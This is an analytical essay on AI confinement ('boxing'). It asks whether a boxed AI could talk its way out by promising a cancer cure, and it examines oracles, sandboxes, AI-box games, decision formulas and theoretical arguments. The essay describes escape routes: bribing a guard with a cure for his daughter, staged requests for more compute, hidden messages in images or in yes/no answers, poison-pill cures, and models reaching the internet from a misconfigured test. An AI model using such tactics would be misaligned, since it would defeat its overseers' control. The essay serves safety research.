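# Could a Boxed AI Talk Its Way Out by Promising Cures? The Evidence on Persuasion and the Case For and Against Confinement

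## What an AI box is and what the operator is asked to do

An AI box is a computer system that holds an AI and lets it affect the world only through a narrow channel, usually text that people read. Boxing is a form of confinement, the safety strategy of limiting what an AI can reach rather than shaping its goals. The people at the other end of the channel are a weak point because they read what the AI writes and some of them can let it out.

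Suppose an AI on a machine with no network connection tells its operator that it has most of a cure for a cancer and needs an internet connection to finish. The operator could plug in the cable. Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, imagined a smaller request, for 10% more computing capacity in return for the cure.

The person at the terminal is the operator, meaning anyone with real power to widen a confined AI's access, whatever their job title. In a badly run laboratory, the operator might be a night janitor with a cellphone, an example from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A careful laboratory would have few operators. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) points out that very few people need direct contact with the AI, so a project can screen and train them. Screened staff could still make mistakes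 under stress, free the AI out of conviction, or plug in a device without realizing that it matters.

The debate goes back to Vernor Vinge in 1993. In March and July 2002, Yudkowsky ran the first AI-box games, in which one person plays the AI and another plays its keeper. David Chalmers took up the subject in 2010, and Roman Yampolskiy in 2012. Also in 2012, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published *Thinking inside the box*.

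### Air gaps, sandboxes and oracles

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a computer and the outside world. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) adds that data crosses the gap only by hand and under human control, as when someone carries a disk from one computer to another. Every useful air gap therefore involves a person, and whoever carries the disk may be an operator in the sense above.

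A sandbox is a restricted software environment in which a program runs. The *Sandbox* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, describes an environment that blocks software from all system resources except those it is authorized to use. A sandbox is weaker than an air gap because the underlying machine may have a network connection, which only other software prevents the program from using.

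Sandboxes and air gaps both have weaknesses. *The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) compared the available mechanisms and noted that people were still finding security holes in sandboxes and in virtual machines, which are simulated computers running inside real ones. Air gaps are more burdensome for developers, who may accidentally defeat them by improvising a connection to get around a technical problem. An air gap also doesn't protect the test data or the hardware from the AI inside, so the paper recommended layering several mechanisms, with alarms that would halt the AI if it got through one of them.

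An oracle is an AI built or restricted to only answer questions. The literature usually pairs it with a box, which is the confinement around the AI. Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies* (2013) rates oracles as strictly safer than general AIs but still not very safe, because the people who question them remain open to traps and to social engineering, which means getting past security by deceiving or persuading a person instead of attacking a machine. These people may also come to depend on the answers.

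### Degrees of access

An AI box can be partly open, since an operator can grant the AI a good deal of access without ever deciding to release it.

| What the AI has | What this lets it do |
|---|---|
| A choice among fixed answers | Pick from a short list that people wrote beforehand |
| A text terminal | Hold a conversation and argue, plead or make offers |
| Richer outputs, such as images and designs | Hand over material that people may use without fully understanding it |
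| More computing power | Work faster or on harder problems, with no new connection to the outside |
| Read-only internet access | Look things up, although every request for a page also sends something out |
| Open internet access | Send messages, use other computers and perhaps copy itself to them |

The order is approximate. More computing power, for instance, changes the quality of what comes through the existing channel, including the next request, without opening a new one.

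Under Yudkowsky's rules for the AI-box game, the AI player wins only if the other player voluntarily lets the AI go. Accepting a complicated blueprint for a manufacturing device or granting read-only internet access doesn't count, even though Yudkowsky acknowledges in the rules that a real AI could obviously use either one to escape. This rule is sensible for a game about persuasion but would be dangerous in a laboratory, where an operator could refuse every request for freedom and still grant a different request that allowed the AI to escape.

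Even the text terminal may give some systems too much access. Babcock and his co-authors thought that nobody should allow an untrusted AI a two-way conversation once it passes some level of intelligence, and that at an even higher level, people should handle even its log files with great care. An image, for example, can carry a hidden message. The right amount of access therefore depends on how capable the AI is, which its makers are trying to find out.

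### Why confine an AI and then talk to it

The usual reason for confining an AI is that it may be misaligned, meaning that its aims conflict with those of the people responsible for it, and they may be unable to tell whether it is. Babcock and colleagues argued that an AI that knows it is being tested will probably want to pass, whether or not it has the property the test is meant to detect. It may also want control of the test environment. So the tests developers need to find out whether the AI is safe to test may themselves be dangerous. A container lets them run those tests at lower risk.

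Developers now routinely box systems far more ordinary than the ones in the thought experiments. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists security measures, which limit what a model can access or affect, as one of three safeguards, alongside monitoring and alignment training. The company said in August 2026 that it now required stronger sandboxes for any work that runs code written by a model, and that it had added controls to cut riskier work off from the internet. It said it was worried about misaligned behavior, such as deception and unauthorized access, in models that are also capable of cyberattacks. Unlike an AI confined to a sealed terminal, the models in these boxes write programs and use tools. The isolation was disruptive enough that a significant number of research jobs were still on hold when OpenAI wrote.

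People build a confined AI because they want answers from it, so a box that nobody reads would be safe but useless. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Chalmers's remark that a truly leakproof system "is impossible, or at least pointless", and Hippke and Learned likewise saw no benefit in running a confined AI without conversing with it. Conversation is also one of the few ways to learn whether to trust the AI. In Yudkowsky's opening dialogue, the person who proposes sealed hardware wants the AI kept there only until its programmers are convinced that it is safe, but they would have to judge that through the same channel the AI would use to mislead them.

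One compromise is to narrow the channel between the AI and its operator. Babcock and his co-authors credit Yampolskiy with the idea of restricting the AI to a small number of multiple-choice questions. They accept that this would stop it from talking its way out, but think it would also cripple the AI's usefulness. They sort containment measures by how much they hinder the work. Light measures are about as much trouble as adopting a software library, medium ones noticeably slow the work, and heavy ones severely hinder it. Limiting an AI to multiple choice would keep it from offering anybody a cure in its own words, but would also keep it from explaining one, making it less useful to a project seeking cures.

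### Honest offers, false offers and true offers with a hidden purpose

An AI making an honest offer has the cure, or can find it, and wants the connection for the reason it gives. An AI making a false offer has no cure and wants the connection for something else. An AI could also offer a cure that works but have a hidden purpose, using its new access for ends its makers would not have allowed.

All of these can look identical on the operator's screen. The rules of Yudkowsky's game include this uncertainty, since a player may choose to portray an honest AI and the other player has no way of knowing that it is honest.

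Laboratory work can separate some of the cases. If the AI hands over a formula first, chemists can make the compound and doctors can run trials. A false offer will fail, as will a sincere one from an AI that was wrong. But a successful trial doesn't distinguish an honest offer from one with a hidden purpose, since the cure is real in both, and it provides very little evidence about what the AI will do with a network connection. In some versions, the cure is the means of escape. Yudkowsky suggested a variant of his game in which the AI could also win by getting the other player to accept a "Trojan Horse gift", and Hippke and Learned asked whether anyone should build a cure that arrives as blueprints for tiny machines nobody understands.

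The order of the exchange matters too. If the AI delivers the cure before asking for anything, people can test it first. If it says it can't finish the cure without an internet connection, the operator has to grant the connection before there is a cure to test. A cautious operator can instead ask what the AI needs from the internet and bring it in on a disk. An honest AI that only needs research papers loses little besides time. A disk won't help if the AI says it needs something no one can carry in, such as live control of laboratory equipment.

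### What has to be settled

The question of whether a boxed AI could talk its way out combines several claims that need different evidence. The weakest claim is that an offer could persuade at least one operator to release the AI at least once. A single well-documented case would establish this, and it would be surprising if it were false, given how much people vary.

A stronger claim is that an offer can reliably persuade operators, so anyone planning to use a box should expect its operator to give in. How often operators would give in depends on who they are, how they have prepared, and whether one of them can act alone. That rate also needs to be compared with how often operators would grant a connection to an AI that only asked politely, because the promise of a cure accounts only for the difference.

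The difference between the two claims shrinks as the number of conversations grows. If each conversation has a chance *p* of ending in release, and the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one release in *n* conversations is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Most people would call an operator steadfast if the chance of release were 1% per conversation, yet over a hundred conversations the chance of at least one release is about 63%. Assuming independence likely overstates the risk, because someone who refused yesterday will probably refuse the same offer today, and a laboratory that notices an attempt can change its staff or switch the machine off.

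Whether an AI can persuade its operator may not settle whether confinement is worth having. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) lists persuading or tricking the gatekeepers as one way for an AI to escape. It also lists reaching the outside world by a means the designers failed to anticipate, and pretending to malfunction so that people lift the containment themselves. Those other routes would remain open even if the operator never yielded. But a box whose operator might yield could still delay an escape or let people catch a dangerous system attempting one, and a developer who also uses monitoring and alignment training isn't relying on the box to hold forever.

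### What each kind of evidence can show

The direct experiment would put an AI with a real cure and unknown motives in front of an operator with the authority to release it, and see whether the operator did. This would be reckless if the AI might be dangerous, so the evidence has to come from other sources.

Theoretical arguments can establish whether a guarantee is available and which assumptions it needs, but they are poor at estimating frequencies. For example, a proof that no method can certify every possible program as harmless doesn't show how often a particular laboratory's box will fail. Role-play games put a person under pressure from a determined opponent, and one win refutes the claim that such persuasion could never work. But the cure and the catastrophe in a game are both make-believe, and Yudkowsky called the results of his own games "strictly anecdotal evidence".

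Controlled experiments on persuasion, unlike the games, have many participants, assign them at random, and include a comparison group that shows what people would have done anyway. But the outcome measured is usually a change of opinion or a small action, and participants rarely have a professional duty to refuse. A shift of several percentage points in agreement with a policy can't be converted directly into a probability that a trained operator will connect a cable. Studies of how patients respond to medical promises, and of how employees respond to deceptive requests, come closer to the operator's situation because the illness or the workplace is real. The persuader in these studies has generally been human, so the results could understate how persuasive a very capable AI would be, or overstate it if people are warier of machines.

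Records of actual incidents are the only evidence about working boxes, and they are better at showing how a box failed than how it would withstand persuasion. In July 2026 the testing firm Irregular notified OpenAI that models in a supposedly offline test had reached the public internet and broken into a real website. Someone had misconfigured the environment, and the models had not talked anyone into anything. Many such cases would show that configuration errors are common, but they would be little help in judging whether operators resist persuasion, because an AI that can already get out has no reason to persuade anyone.

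## The argument about the offered cure

Hippke and Learned came to this subject from astronomy. They wanted to know whether people could safely open a long message from another civilization, and they imagined one with a friendly greeting and an attached "galactic library" in the form of an AI. A small group inside a government receives the message, keeps it secret, runs the code on a computer in a box on the Moon with remote-controlled fusion bombs, and then starts talking to the AI.

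The AI first offers a cancer cure in exchange for 10% more computing capacity. Then it makes a private offer to a guard whose daughter is dying. Eventually the public hears about the AI, and many people want it released. Hippke and Learned conclude that the AI will get out.

*On Controllability of AI* supports the view that people couldn't control a superintelligence by quoting the astronomers' claim that no safety procedure can contain every threat. But the astronomers thought the risk from a message was very small and the possible benefit very large, so they "strongly encourage" people to read one if it arrives.

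### The trade for computing power

The first offer can be written out as an argument:

1. A cure for cancer is worth far more than 10% of a computer's capacity.
2. The extra capacity does no harm by itself.
3. So the keepers should accept the offer.
4. Accepting it begins a trade with no clear limit.
5. So the AI will eventually buy its way out.

Hippke and Learned leave the second premise unstated. The AI's request sounds trivial because the keepers give up little, but the danger depends on what the AI can do with the extra computing capacity. Even so, a single increase of 10% is hard to fear. The keepers chose the size of the computer, and if making it 10% larger is enough for a catastrophe, they had almost no safety margin to begin with. Repeated trades are more worrying because the increases compound. Eight of them more than double the capacity, and twenty-five multiply it more than tenfold.

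Premise 4 is the weak one. People who agree to one exchange can refuse the next, and they can limit the AI's computing capacity before the first conversation. Giving the AI more computing power doesn't commit them to giving it a network connection. But if the first cure works, the AI's next offer is more believable and its keepers know better what they would be refusing. An AI that wants to leave therefore has a good reason to deal honestly at first. The argument explains why sensible people might start trading with the AI, but it doesn't show that they would release it.

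### The guard and the public

The AI makes its second offer during a nightly conversation with a guard, in return for a "small price" that Hippke and Learned do not specify. They argue that every prison has human guards and that the AI will find one who wants something badly enough. Armstrong had already made a similar argument in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. He wrote that altruism is no defense, because a superintelligent oracle can offer a world without disease or poverty as easily as it can offer a bribe. It could also guess each person's weaknesses and exploit rivalries inside the institution.

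Hippke and Learned say only that we can never exclude human error and emotion, which is surely right. But an escape also depends on other conditions, and a project can make each of them harder to meet. The AI has to find out about the guard's daughter, and the guard has to talk to it without a colleague reading the conversation. He needs the power to grant what it asks, which is doubtful if the machine is on the Moon. He also has to turn text into medicine, which for most drugs means finding a chemist who will help in secret.

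The order of the exchange matters too. The guard can take the cure and keep the AI confined if it writes out the whole treatment first, but if he releases it first, he has only its word that it will provide the cure. An AI might get around this by providing the treatment in stages, with enough in the first to make the girl visibly better.

The public demand for release depends on a longer chain of events. Somebody leaks the secret, a movement forms around the AI's promises, the movement perhaps becomes a majority, and a democratic government gives in. A dictatorship might hold out, but dictatorships eventually fall. Hippke and Learned hedge most of these links ("maybe (or maybe not)" a majority) but state the conclusion without a hedge. Because the probabilities multiply, a chain of five events that each have an 80% chance of following from the one before has about a 33% chance of happening.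 They fall back on the claim that any nonzero chance of escape in each period makes escape certain in time, which is a separate argument about whether confinement can be guaranteed.

Part of this chain has a real counterpart. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that criticizes the technology industry, says one of the most common arguments it hears from AI executives is that superintelligent AI will cure cancer, so anyone who slows it down is essentially letting people die. Politicians make the promise too, including US Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, according to the magazine The Argument. So a promised cure can become a political argument without any leak, and before the AI meant to deliver it exists. The argument also attracts rebuttals, including a podcast episode from the Center. And a government with a boxed AI could reply that it will accept the cure and keep the AI confined,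 which Hippke and Learned don't consider.

### Handing the cure over as text

A cure is information, so an AI that can type an offer can also type a formula, a manufacturing method and a dosing schedule, and people can then make and administer the cure. This is a strong objection to the original scenario, where the AI apparently already has the cure and is withholding it in exchange for its release.

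Holding back the cure is also evidence about the AI. An AI that cared about patients would have little reason to bargain with their lives. Suppose the keepers are 99% confident that their AI is safe, and that a safe AI would bargain like this 1% of the time and an unsafe one 50% of the time. After hearing the offer, they should be only about 66% confident. These figures are invented, but it is hard to see how such an offer could make the keepers more confident.

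*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) describes two ways of removing the motive to bargain. The paper assumes an oracle whose strongest goal is to escape and which could give at least one answer that would eventually get it released. The first design, the counterfactual oracle, is certain to shut down before anyone reads its answer, so it gains nothing by manipulating the reader. The second, the low-bandwidth oracle, is a form of the multiple-choice box that can only pick from a list of answers people know or strongly suspect to be safe, such as several hundred compounds that chemists have already listed.

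Armstrong also proposed a way to use an AI to find a treatment for cancer, in a forum post called *AI, cure this fake person's fake cancer!*. Programmers would write an extremely detailed model of a sealed room containing a patient with advanced cancer, surgical tools and equipment for mixing chemicals. They would define the AI's goals entirely in terms of that room, so that it had no preferences about the real world. At first the AI would probably kill the simulated patient by exploiting some hole in the definition of "alive and not having cancer". The programmers would tighten the definition and run the AI again until the patient survived, then study what it had done and adapt it for real patients.

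The design would make a very good box, but nobody can yet build the model it needs. Armstrong thought the model would have to be at least a whole-brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in software, and he called the problem of using a cruder model unsolved. One reader pointed out that a simulation that good might be conscious, in which case the programmers would have built a torture chamber. Another thought the AI might decide that the only lasting cure was to stop the outside world from giving its patients cancer. Armstrong replied that the AI's goals should refer only to the model and that the programmers should reset the AI after each run.

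### Requests for data, experiments and computing power

The reply about text assumes that the AI can finish the cure with what it has, but the AI may say that it can't. In *What's the problem with Oracular AIs*, an online discussion, one participant asks how a boxed superintelligence could kill them if its only output is one text explaining how to make a perfect battery. Another answers with a few short stories. In one, the AI says that it can't work out everything about the world from a poor copy of Wikipedia and asks for mechanical equipment. The user refuses but agrees to carry out its experiments by hand. The experiments look safe, the AI asks for more, and after a few rounds the world ends. In another, the AI designs a battery that would need a factory in orbit, says that the problem has become very hard, and suggests adding computing power. The engineer who comes to install it talks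 with the AI while the user is away at lunch.

These stories show how naturally a request for access can come up during honest-looking work. They are less convincing about what happens next, because they jump from harmless-looking experiments to the end of the world without describing the step in between. The person who asked the question also reasonably objected that an AI whose only goal is to produce the best text it can by the deadline wouldn't use the text to ask for more computing power, since even a mediocre battery design would meet that goal better than a request. The storyteller conceded this for one of the stories but argued that the AI might never have to ask, because people would widen its access anyway. A conversation is more useful than a single text, a few mechanical arms are more useful still, and developers have competitors.

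Fortune (2025), in an article about US government spending on supercomputers for cancer research, described the bottleneck as "Data, not compute". In the Future of Life Institute's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer*, the physician-scientist Emilia Javorsky argues more broadly that biology's complexity, poor data and bad incentives hold back cures more than a shortage of intelligence does. If so, an AI that promised to cure cancer and asked only for 10% more computing capacity would be asking for the wrong thing. An honest one would be more likely to ask for patient records and the results of new trials.

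People can bring in patient records on disk, just as they could research papers, and run the trials themselves, although the delay could be long if the AI needs many rounds of experiments. But Armstrong warned that a superintelligence could deduce a great deal from any information people gave it, and that they wouldn't know how much they had revealed. A set of cancer records might even include those of the guard's daughter, so the project would at least want to remove the names.

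### The checking problem

If the AI hands over a treatment, medicine already has a way to test it without trusting its inventor. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* summarizes the trial stages described by the FDA, the US drug regulator. Phase 1 tests safety and dosage in 20 to 100 people, and about 70% of drugs move on. Phase 2 tests whether the drug seems to work in up to several hundred patients, and about a third move on. Phase 3 takes one to four years and involves 300 to 3,000 patients, and 25% to 30% of drugs pass. Multiplying these rates shows that only about 6% or 7% of the drugs that enter Phase 1 pass all three phases, so a false cure has little chance of getting through.

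A trial can show that a treatment shrinks tumors and keeps patients alive without revealing everything else the treatment does. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence limit. About 20.6 million people were diagnosed with cancer in 2024, according to *Global cancer statistics 2024* (2026) from IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency. A harm at that rate would affect some 20,000 of them if all were treated. A trial would also miss a harm that took ten years to appear.

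Doctors accept ordinary drugs without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out its mechanism. But an ordinary drug's hidden effects are accidental, while a hostile designer could choose effects that a trial wouldn't detect. Armstrong called these "poison pills".

Yudkowsky gives the strongest version of the problem in *AGI Ruin*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A very capable AI's output affects a world that people only partly understand, so they can't tell from inspecting the output whether its consequences will be good. They could foresee all the effects of the AI's plan only if it were much weaker than they are in that field. He compares them to someone in the thirteenth century who could study every part of an air conditioner's design and still not see why the air comes out cold.

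Formal proof doesn't help much here. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers accepting only outputs that a computer can verify as proofs, but rejects the idea partly because almost nothing people want from a powerful AI comes in a form they know how to verify. No one knows how to verify a cancer drug this way, for example.

How serious this is depends on the kind of cure. Yudkowsky has in mind plans powerful enough to change the course of history. Hippke and Learned's other example, blueprints for nanobots that nobody understands, leaves a lot of room to hide such a plan, while a pill with a few dozen atoms in each molecule leaves much less. The keepers could insist on the simplest treatment that works and refuse anything that copies itself or contains a program, but they would lose some cures that way.

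Armstrong's own suggestion was to ask the AI only questions that people could eventually answer themselves, and then to check exhaustively a random sample of, say, a thousand answers, without the AI knowing which ones they would check. This is a sensible way to estimate an AI's trustworthiness on that kind of question. But how to treat a disease that medicine has failed to cure for a century may be a different kind of question, and the AI's proposed cure would be only one answer.

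### The decision in numbers

Let *q* be the chance that the AI is safe, *B* the number of lives the cure would save, and *a* the share of *B* that people could get without granting access. Let *C* be the number of lives lost if they grant access and the AI isn't safe. Access adds only the part of the benefit that the text channel can't deliver, which is (1 − *a*)*B*. Granting it pays only if

*q*(1 − *a*)*B* > (1 − *q*)*C*,

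which is the same as

*q* > *C* / (*C* + (1 − *a*)*B*).

IARC estimates that 9.8 million people died of cancer in 2024. Clinical Services Journal's *Cancer deaths expected to rise to over 18 million in 2050* reports an estimate of 10.4 million for 2023. So 10 million is a fair figure for one year's deaths, and 100 million for about a decade's. For *C*, we can use everyone alive, or about 8 billion people.

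| Lives saved (*B*) | Share available without access (*a*) | *q* must exceed | Largest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0 | 0.99875 | about 1 in 800 |
| 10 million | 0.9 | 0.999875 | about 1 in 8,000 |
| 100 million | 0 | 0.988 | about 1 in 80 |
| 100 million | 0.9 | 0.99875 | about 1 in 800 |

These standards are demanding. Someone who was 90% sure that the AI was safe could justify the connection only if it saved about 890 million lives, or roughly 89 years of cancer deaths at the present rate. The formula also requires more precision than anyone has. In the first row, the answer changes between 99.8% and 99.9% confidence, and no existing test of an AI can distinguish the two.

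The keepers have more control over the share *a* than over the other numbers in this argument. Every improvement in how they bring data to the AI and run trials for it raises *a*, which reduces what they would gain by opening the box.

The formula treats access as all or nothing, but in Hippke and Learned's first offer the AI would get only 10% more computing capacity, and an unsafe AI might still be stuck with that. To account for this, we can replace *C* with *rC*, where *r* is the amount by which the access raises an unsafe AI's chance of causing the catastrophe. If *r* is 1 in 100, then with *B* at 10 million and *a* at 0, *q* has to exceed only about 0.89. Taking the first trade could therefore be reasonable, provided the keepers are right about *r*. They would have to estimate *r* again for each new request, because the AI becomes more capable with each increase.

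### What the formula leaves out

The formula's most important omission is what happens if the keepers refuse. It counts 8 billion deaths as the harm from a catastrophe, although all of those people will die eventually without one. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts years of life instead and gets a very different answer. He supposes that the average person has 40 years left and that a successful superintelligence would end aging, which would raise the figure to about 1,400. If launching it carries a risk *x* of killing everyone immediately, launching increases life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%.

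In the terms used above, *q* would only have to exceed 0.03. Bostrom reaches this result because everybody alive shares in the benefit, the benefit is enormous, and the alternative in his simplest model is never to have superintelligence at all. A cure for cancer is a much smaller benefit. If it added three years to the average person's 40 (a round number for illustration), the same calculation would allow a risk of about 7%. If refusing only meant that the cure arrived a year later by another route, roughly one year's deaths would be at stake, as in the first row of the table. The acceptable risk therefore depends heavily on whether refusing would delay the cure or rule it out forever, and the AI has an obvious interest in persuading its keepers that it would rule it out.

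The keepers can refuse today and accept next year, when they may know more about the AI, but once they grant access they may not be able to take it back. Bostrom's later models allow for safety improving over time, and in many of them the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. During that pause, people have a powerful AI that they haven't yet released, so even Bostrom's argument for speed leaves some room for confinement. Discounting future years generally favors a longer wait, because it reduces the benefits, which mostly come late, more than the risk, which is immediate.

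Bostrom deliberately considers only people who are already alive. Counting everyone who might be born later would make *C* vastly larger than 8 billion and push the acceptable risk toward zero. The statistician Olle Häggström, who is 58 and thinks an AI catastrophe could kill him before he reaches 65, strongly objects to Bostrom's conclusions. He wrote in *Full speed ahead* that he finds the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

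The formula also assumes that the cure works. If a safe AI has only a 50% chance of being right about the cure, *B* is halved, and the acceptable risk in the first row falls to about 1 in 1,600.

### One operator's private stake

The calculation is different for the guard whose daughter is dying. If he refuses, she dies. If he grants access, she lives if the AI is safe, and everyone dies if it isn't. She was about to die anyway, so she loses very little in the catastrophe. A guard who cared only about her would take the offer at any *q* above zero.

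Most people also care about other things. Give the daughter's life a weight of 1, and let *v* be the total weight of everything else the guard would lose in a catastrophe. Accepting is better by his values when *q* > *v*/(1 + *v*). If *v* consists of his own life, his wife's and his son's, each with a weight of 1, *q* has to exceed 0.75. If he also gives each of 8 billion strangers a billionth of his daughter's weight, *v* rises by 8 and *q* has to exceed about 0.92. The threshold in the first row of the table was 0.99875. So even if the guard and the project agreed on every fact, including a 95% chance that the AI was safe, it would be worth releasing by his calculation but far too dangerous by the project's.

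*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds a similar gap for whole organizations. Its author was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even greater risks.

Receiving the cure as text helps the guard less than it helps the world. If the project needs five years of trials before it can use the formula, most future patients still benefit, and *a* is high. But the guard's daughter will be dead by then, so for her *a* is close to zero unless doctors are willing to give her an untested treatment. The project could promise early treatment to the families of its staff, which would be unfair to other patients but would give the guard less reason to deal with the AI in private.

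A lab can't avoid the problem by hiring only guards with no stake in cancer. IARC puts the lifetime chance of developing the disease at 1 in 5, so in a team of ten there is about an 89% chance that at least one member will get it, even without counting their families. Requiring more than one person to approve access is more practical. The calculation shows only that a guard could accept the offer without being stupid or confused, and how often real people act on medical promises is an empirical question.

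### Refusing every offer

An operator can avoid these calculations by refusing every offer. The operator then doesn't have to judge whether the AI is sincere, and an AI that knows about the policy has less reason to make offers. But the operator will also refuse offers from honest AIs, which have no sure way to prove that they are honest.

Suppose that 99 out of 100 AIs making such an offer are safe, and that each has a cure that would save 10 million lives but can't deliver it without access. On average, accepting saves 9.9 million lives and loses 80 million, so refusing is right. But in 99 cases out of 100, the AI was telling the truth and 10 million people die because the operators refused. The operators would probably never find out whether the AI had been safe, and critics who said it had been would usually be right. That would make the policy hard to defend in public, apart from its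 wider harm to society.

A narrower rule would refuse the AI access but accept and test any treatment it sends through the text channel. If people can get 90% of the benefit that way, turning down an honest AI's request for a connection would mean 1 million lives lost instead of 10 million.

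## Can confinement be guaranteed? The theoretical arguments

A policy of refusing access works only if the operators keep to it and the AI has no other way out. Several writers have argued that nobody could guarantee this against an AI far more intelligent than its operators. Most of their arguments are thought experiments about minds, and one is a mathematical proof. The arguments support different conclusions.

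### A prisoner who thinks a million times faster

The engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could physically confine superhuman machines, or bind them with rules, and then safely examine and use their results. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, replied that confinement is "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being confined to their own house, with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. He had little doubt that the prisoner, given years of their own time, could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

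At that ratio, a year passes for the prisoner about every 32 seconds. A master who takes a minute to read a message and type an answer gives the prisoner nearly two years to plan the next message.

But extra time helps the prisoner only if there is some advice that the masters would follow and that would free the prisoner. If the masters stick to a good enough rule, no such advice exists, however long the prisoner thinks. A chess player with unlimited time still loses a lost position against correct play. The prisoner also learns about the masters only at the masters' speed, so a thousand years of planning might rest on a few pages of evidence. And the masters of a real AI can slow its thinking by running it on slower hardware.

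In Vinge's defense, the masters probably wouldn't play correctly. They built a fast AI to get a lot of advice from it, and they would be tempted to act on advice they couldn't fully check.

Vinge himself didn't think speed was the main danger. He called a human-like mind that only runs faster "weak superhumanity", and he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of experience. "Strong superhumanity" would be a better kind of mind. It would be harder to confine, but the house analogy is not much of a guide to it, because readers can't work out what they would do with a mind they don't have.

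### A box that leaks nothing

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered building AIs inside simulated worlds, where they could act freely without affecting our world. People would watch them and give them access to the real world only after judging them benign. Chalmers called the ideal version of this plan the leakproof singularity. He dismissed it as impossible or pointless because people can't learn anything from an AI without observing it, and observing it lets information out of the box.

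This is hard to dispute, but information can leak out without the AI getting out, as it does through a temperature gauge on the side of the computer. Chalmers needs a further premise, that some of the things an AI could say or do would lead people to release it. He thought a vastly superhuman AI could find them by reverse engineering human psychology, and he gave promises to cure disease as an example. He also thought that preventing conversation with the AI wouldn't help, because an AI that had read human texts could behave, inside its simulated world, in whatever way would make the people watching let it out.

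Chalmers therefore wanted to stop information from leaking in as well. The AI's makers would tell it nothing about people and would avoid quirks in the simulated world that hinted at a designer. They might give that world a simple physics and run the AI's thinking as a separate process, so that an AI examining its simulated body would find no brain to tamper with. These precautions suit an AI that people only want to study, but one meant to cure cancer would have to know a great deal about human bodies.

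Chalmers concluded that a superintelligence that wanted to escape almost certainly would. But he thought confinement was more promising for AIs only somewhat more intelligent than people, and he expected at least an initial period in which researchers could watch such systems without handing over control. His argument rules out a perfect box for any useful AI. Whether an imperfect box would fail depends on the further premise about how people react to messages, which he supported mainly by pointing to how intelligent the AI would be.

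### Why box an oracle that can talk?

In 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom analyzed ways of controlling and using an oracle. In a shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, Armstrong gave two main reasons for using a box even if the oracle can talk its way out of it.

One argument for confinement is that it removes the ways to escape other than persuasion. An AI with access to a factory would have many such ways, and a sealed room removes all of them. Armstrong preferred crude barriers to sophisticated ones because an oracle might hack an advanced electronic lock, but it can't break down a wall without limbs.

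Armstrong's other reason is that a safe oracle is easier to specify than a safe independent AI. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want to give an independent AI their own values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. He estimated that specifying a safe oracle is many orders of magnitude easier, but admitted that this was only a rough heuristic. Groups that agree on accuracy may also still disagree about which questions anyone should be allowed to ask.

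Armstrong's claim that oracles are strictly safer than unrestricted AIs is easy to defend if it compares the same AI with and without a box, because an unboxed AI can do everything a boxed one can do by sending text. The comparison is less clear if the box makes people willing to run an AI they would otherwise leave off.

Social engineering remains a risk, and Armstrong suggested limiting the oracle to answering "yes", "no" or "undetermined". This slows an attack without ruling it out. Each answer carries at most about 1.6 bits, so a thousand answers could carry a message of about 200 characters to someone looking for one. Even without a hidden message, a series of answers could do harm by steering research in a direction the oracle prefers. Resetting the oracle after every run would make long plans harder. Armstrong also suggested putting the same question to several different oracles that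 can't communicate, since they would all have to choose the same lie for the deception to work.

He was less hopeful about tempting the oracle with something it is forbidden to reach. This trap can expose an early, clumsy system, but a superintelligent one would recognize it.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave similar advice in 2019. If people knew that superintelligence was only ten years away, he wrote, they should build an oracle with no internet access and tightly restricted answers rather than a general-purpose agent. He didn't think this would remove the motive to escape, because an oracle with the goal of answering well could do better with more computing power, and better still by controlling which questions people asked.

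### What a container would have to do

Computer scientists worked on confinement long before anyone applied it to superintelligence. In 1973 Butler Lampson asked how to stop an ordinary program from passing its user's data to somebody else, including through channels not designed for communication. Yampolskiy (2012) adapted the problem to AI in *Leakproofing the singularity*. He defined the task as keeping an AI in an environment from which it can't exchange information with the outside, through open or hidden channels, without authorization from the people in charge of the confinement.

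Because of the last condition, a container could fully meet this definition even if the AI offered a cure and persuaded the person in charge to authorize a connection.

Yampolskiy proposed a protocol for a more secure box, but claimed only that it might delay the harm while letting people benefit. He also held that nobody should ever let an AI out. Chalmers wasn't sure he agreed. He thought somebody would probably build an unconfined AI eventually, and that it would be better if the first one were benign. If he is right, confining one AI permanently doesn't protect people from an unconfined one built later.

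Babcock and colleagues asked for a container in which developers can safely and reliably test AIs, even ones whose motives and abilities they don't know. It has to stop the AI from copying itself to other computers, protect the test from tampering, and keep the developers from being talked into something dangerous. It also has to let out enough information for the tests to be worth running.

The hard part is guarding against "abilities they don't know". Bank vault designers know roughly what drills exist, and they rate a vault by how long it resists them. Nobody can rate a box this way against an AI that might find a weakness the box's designers never thought of. A guarantee would have to hold against every possible AI, and computability theory addresses whether such a guarantee is possible.

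### The proof from the halting problem

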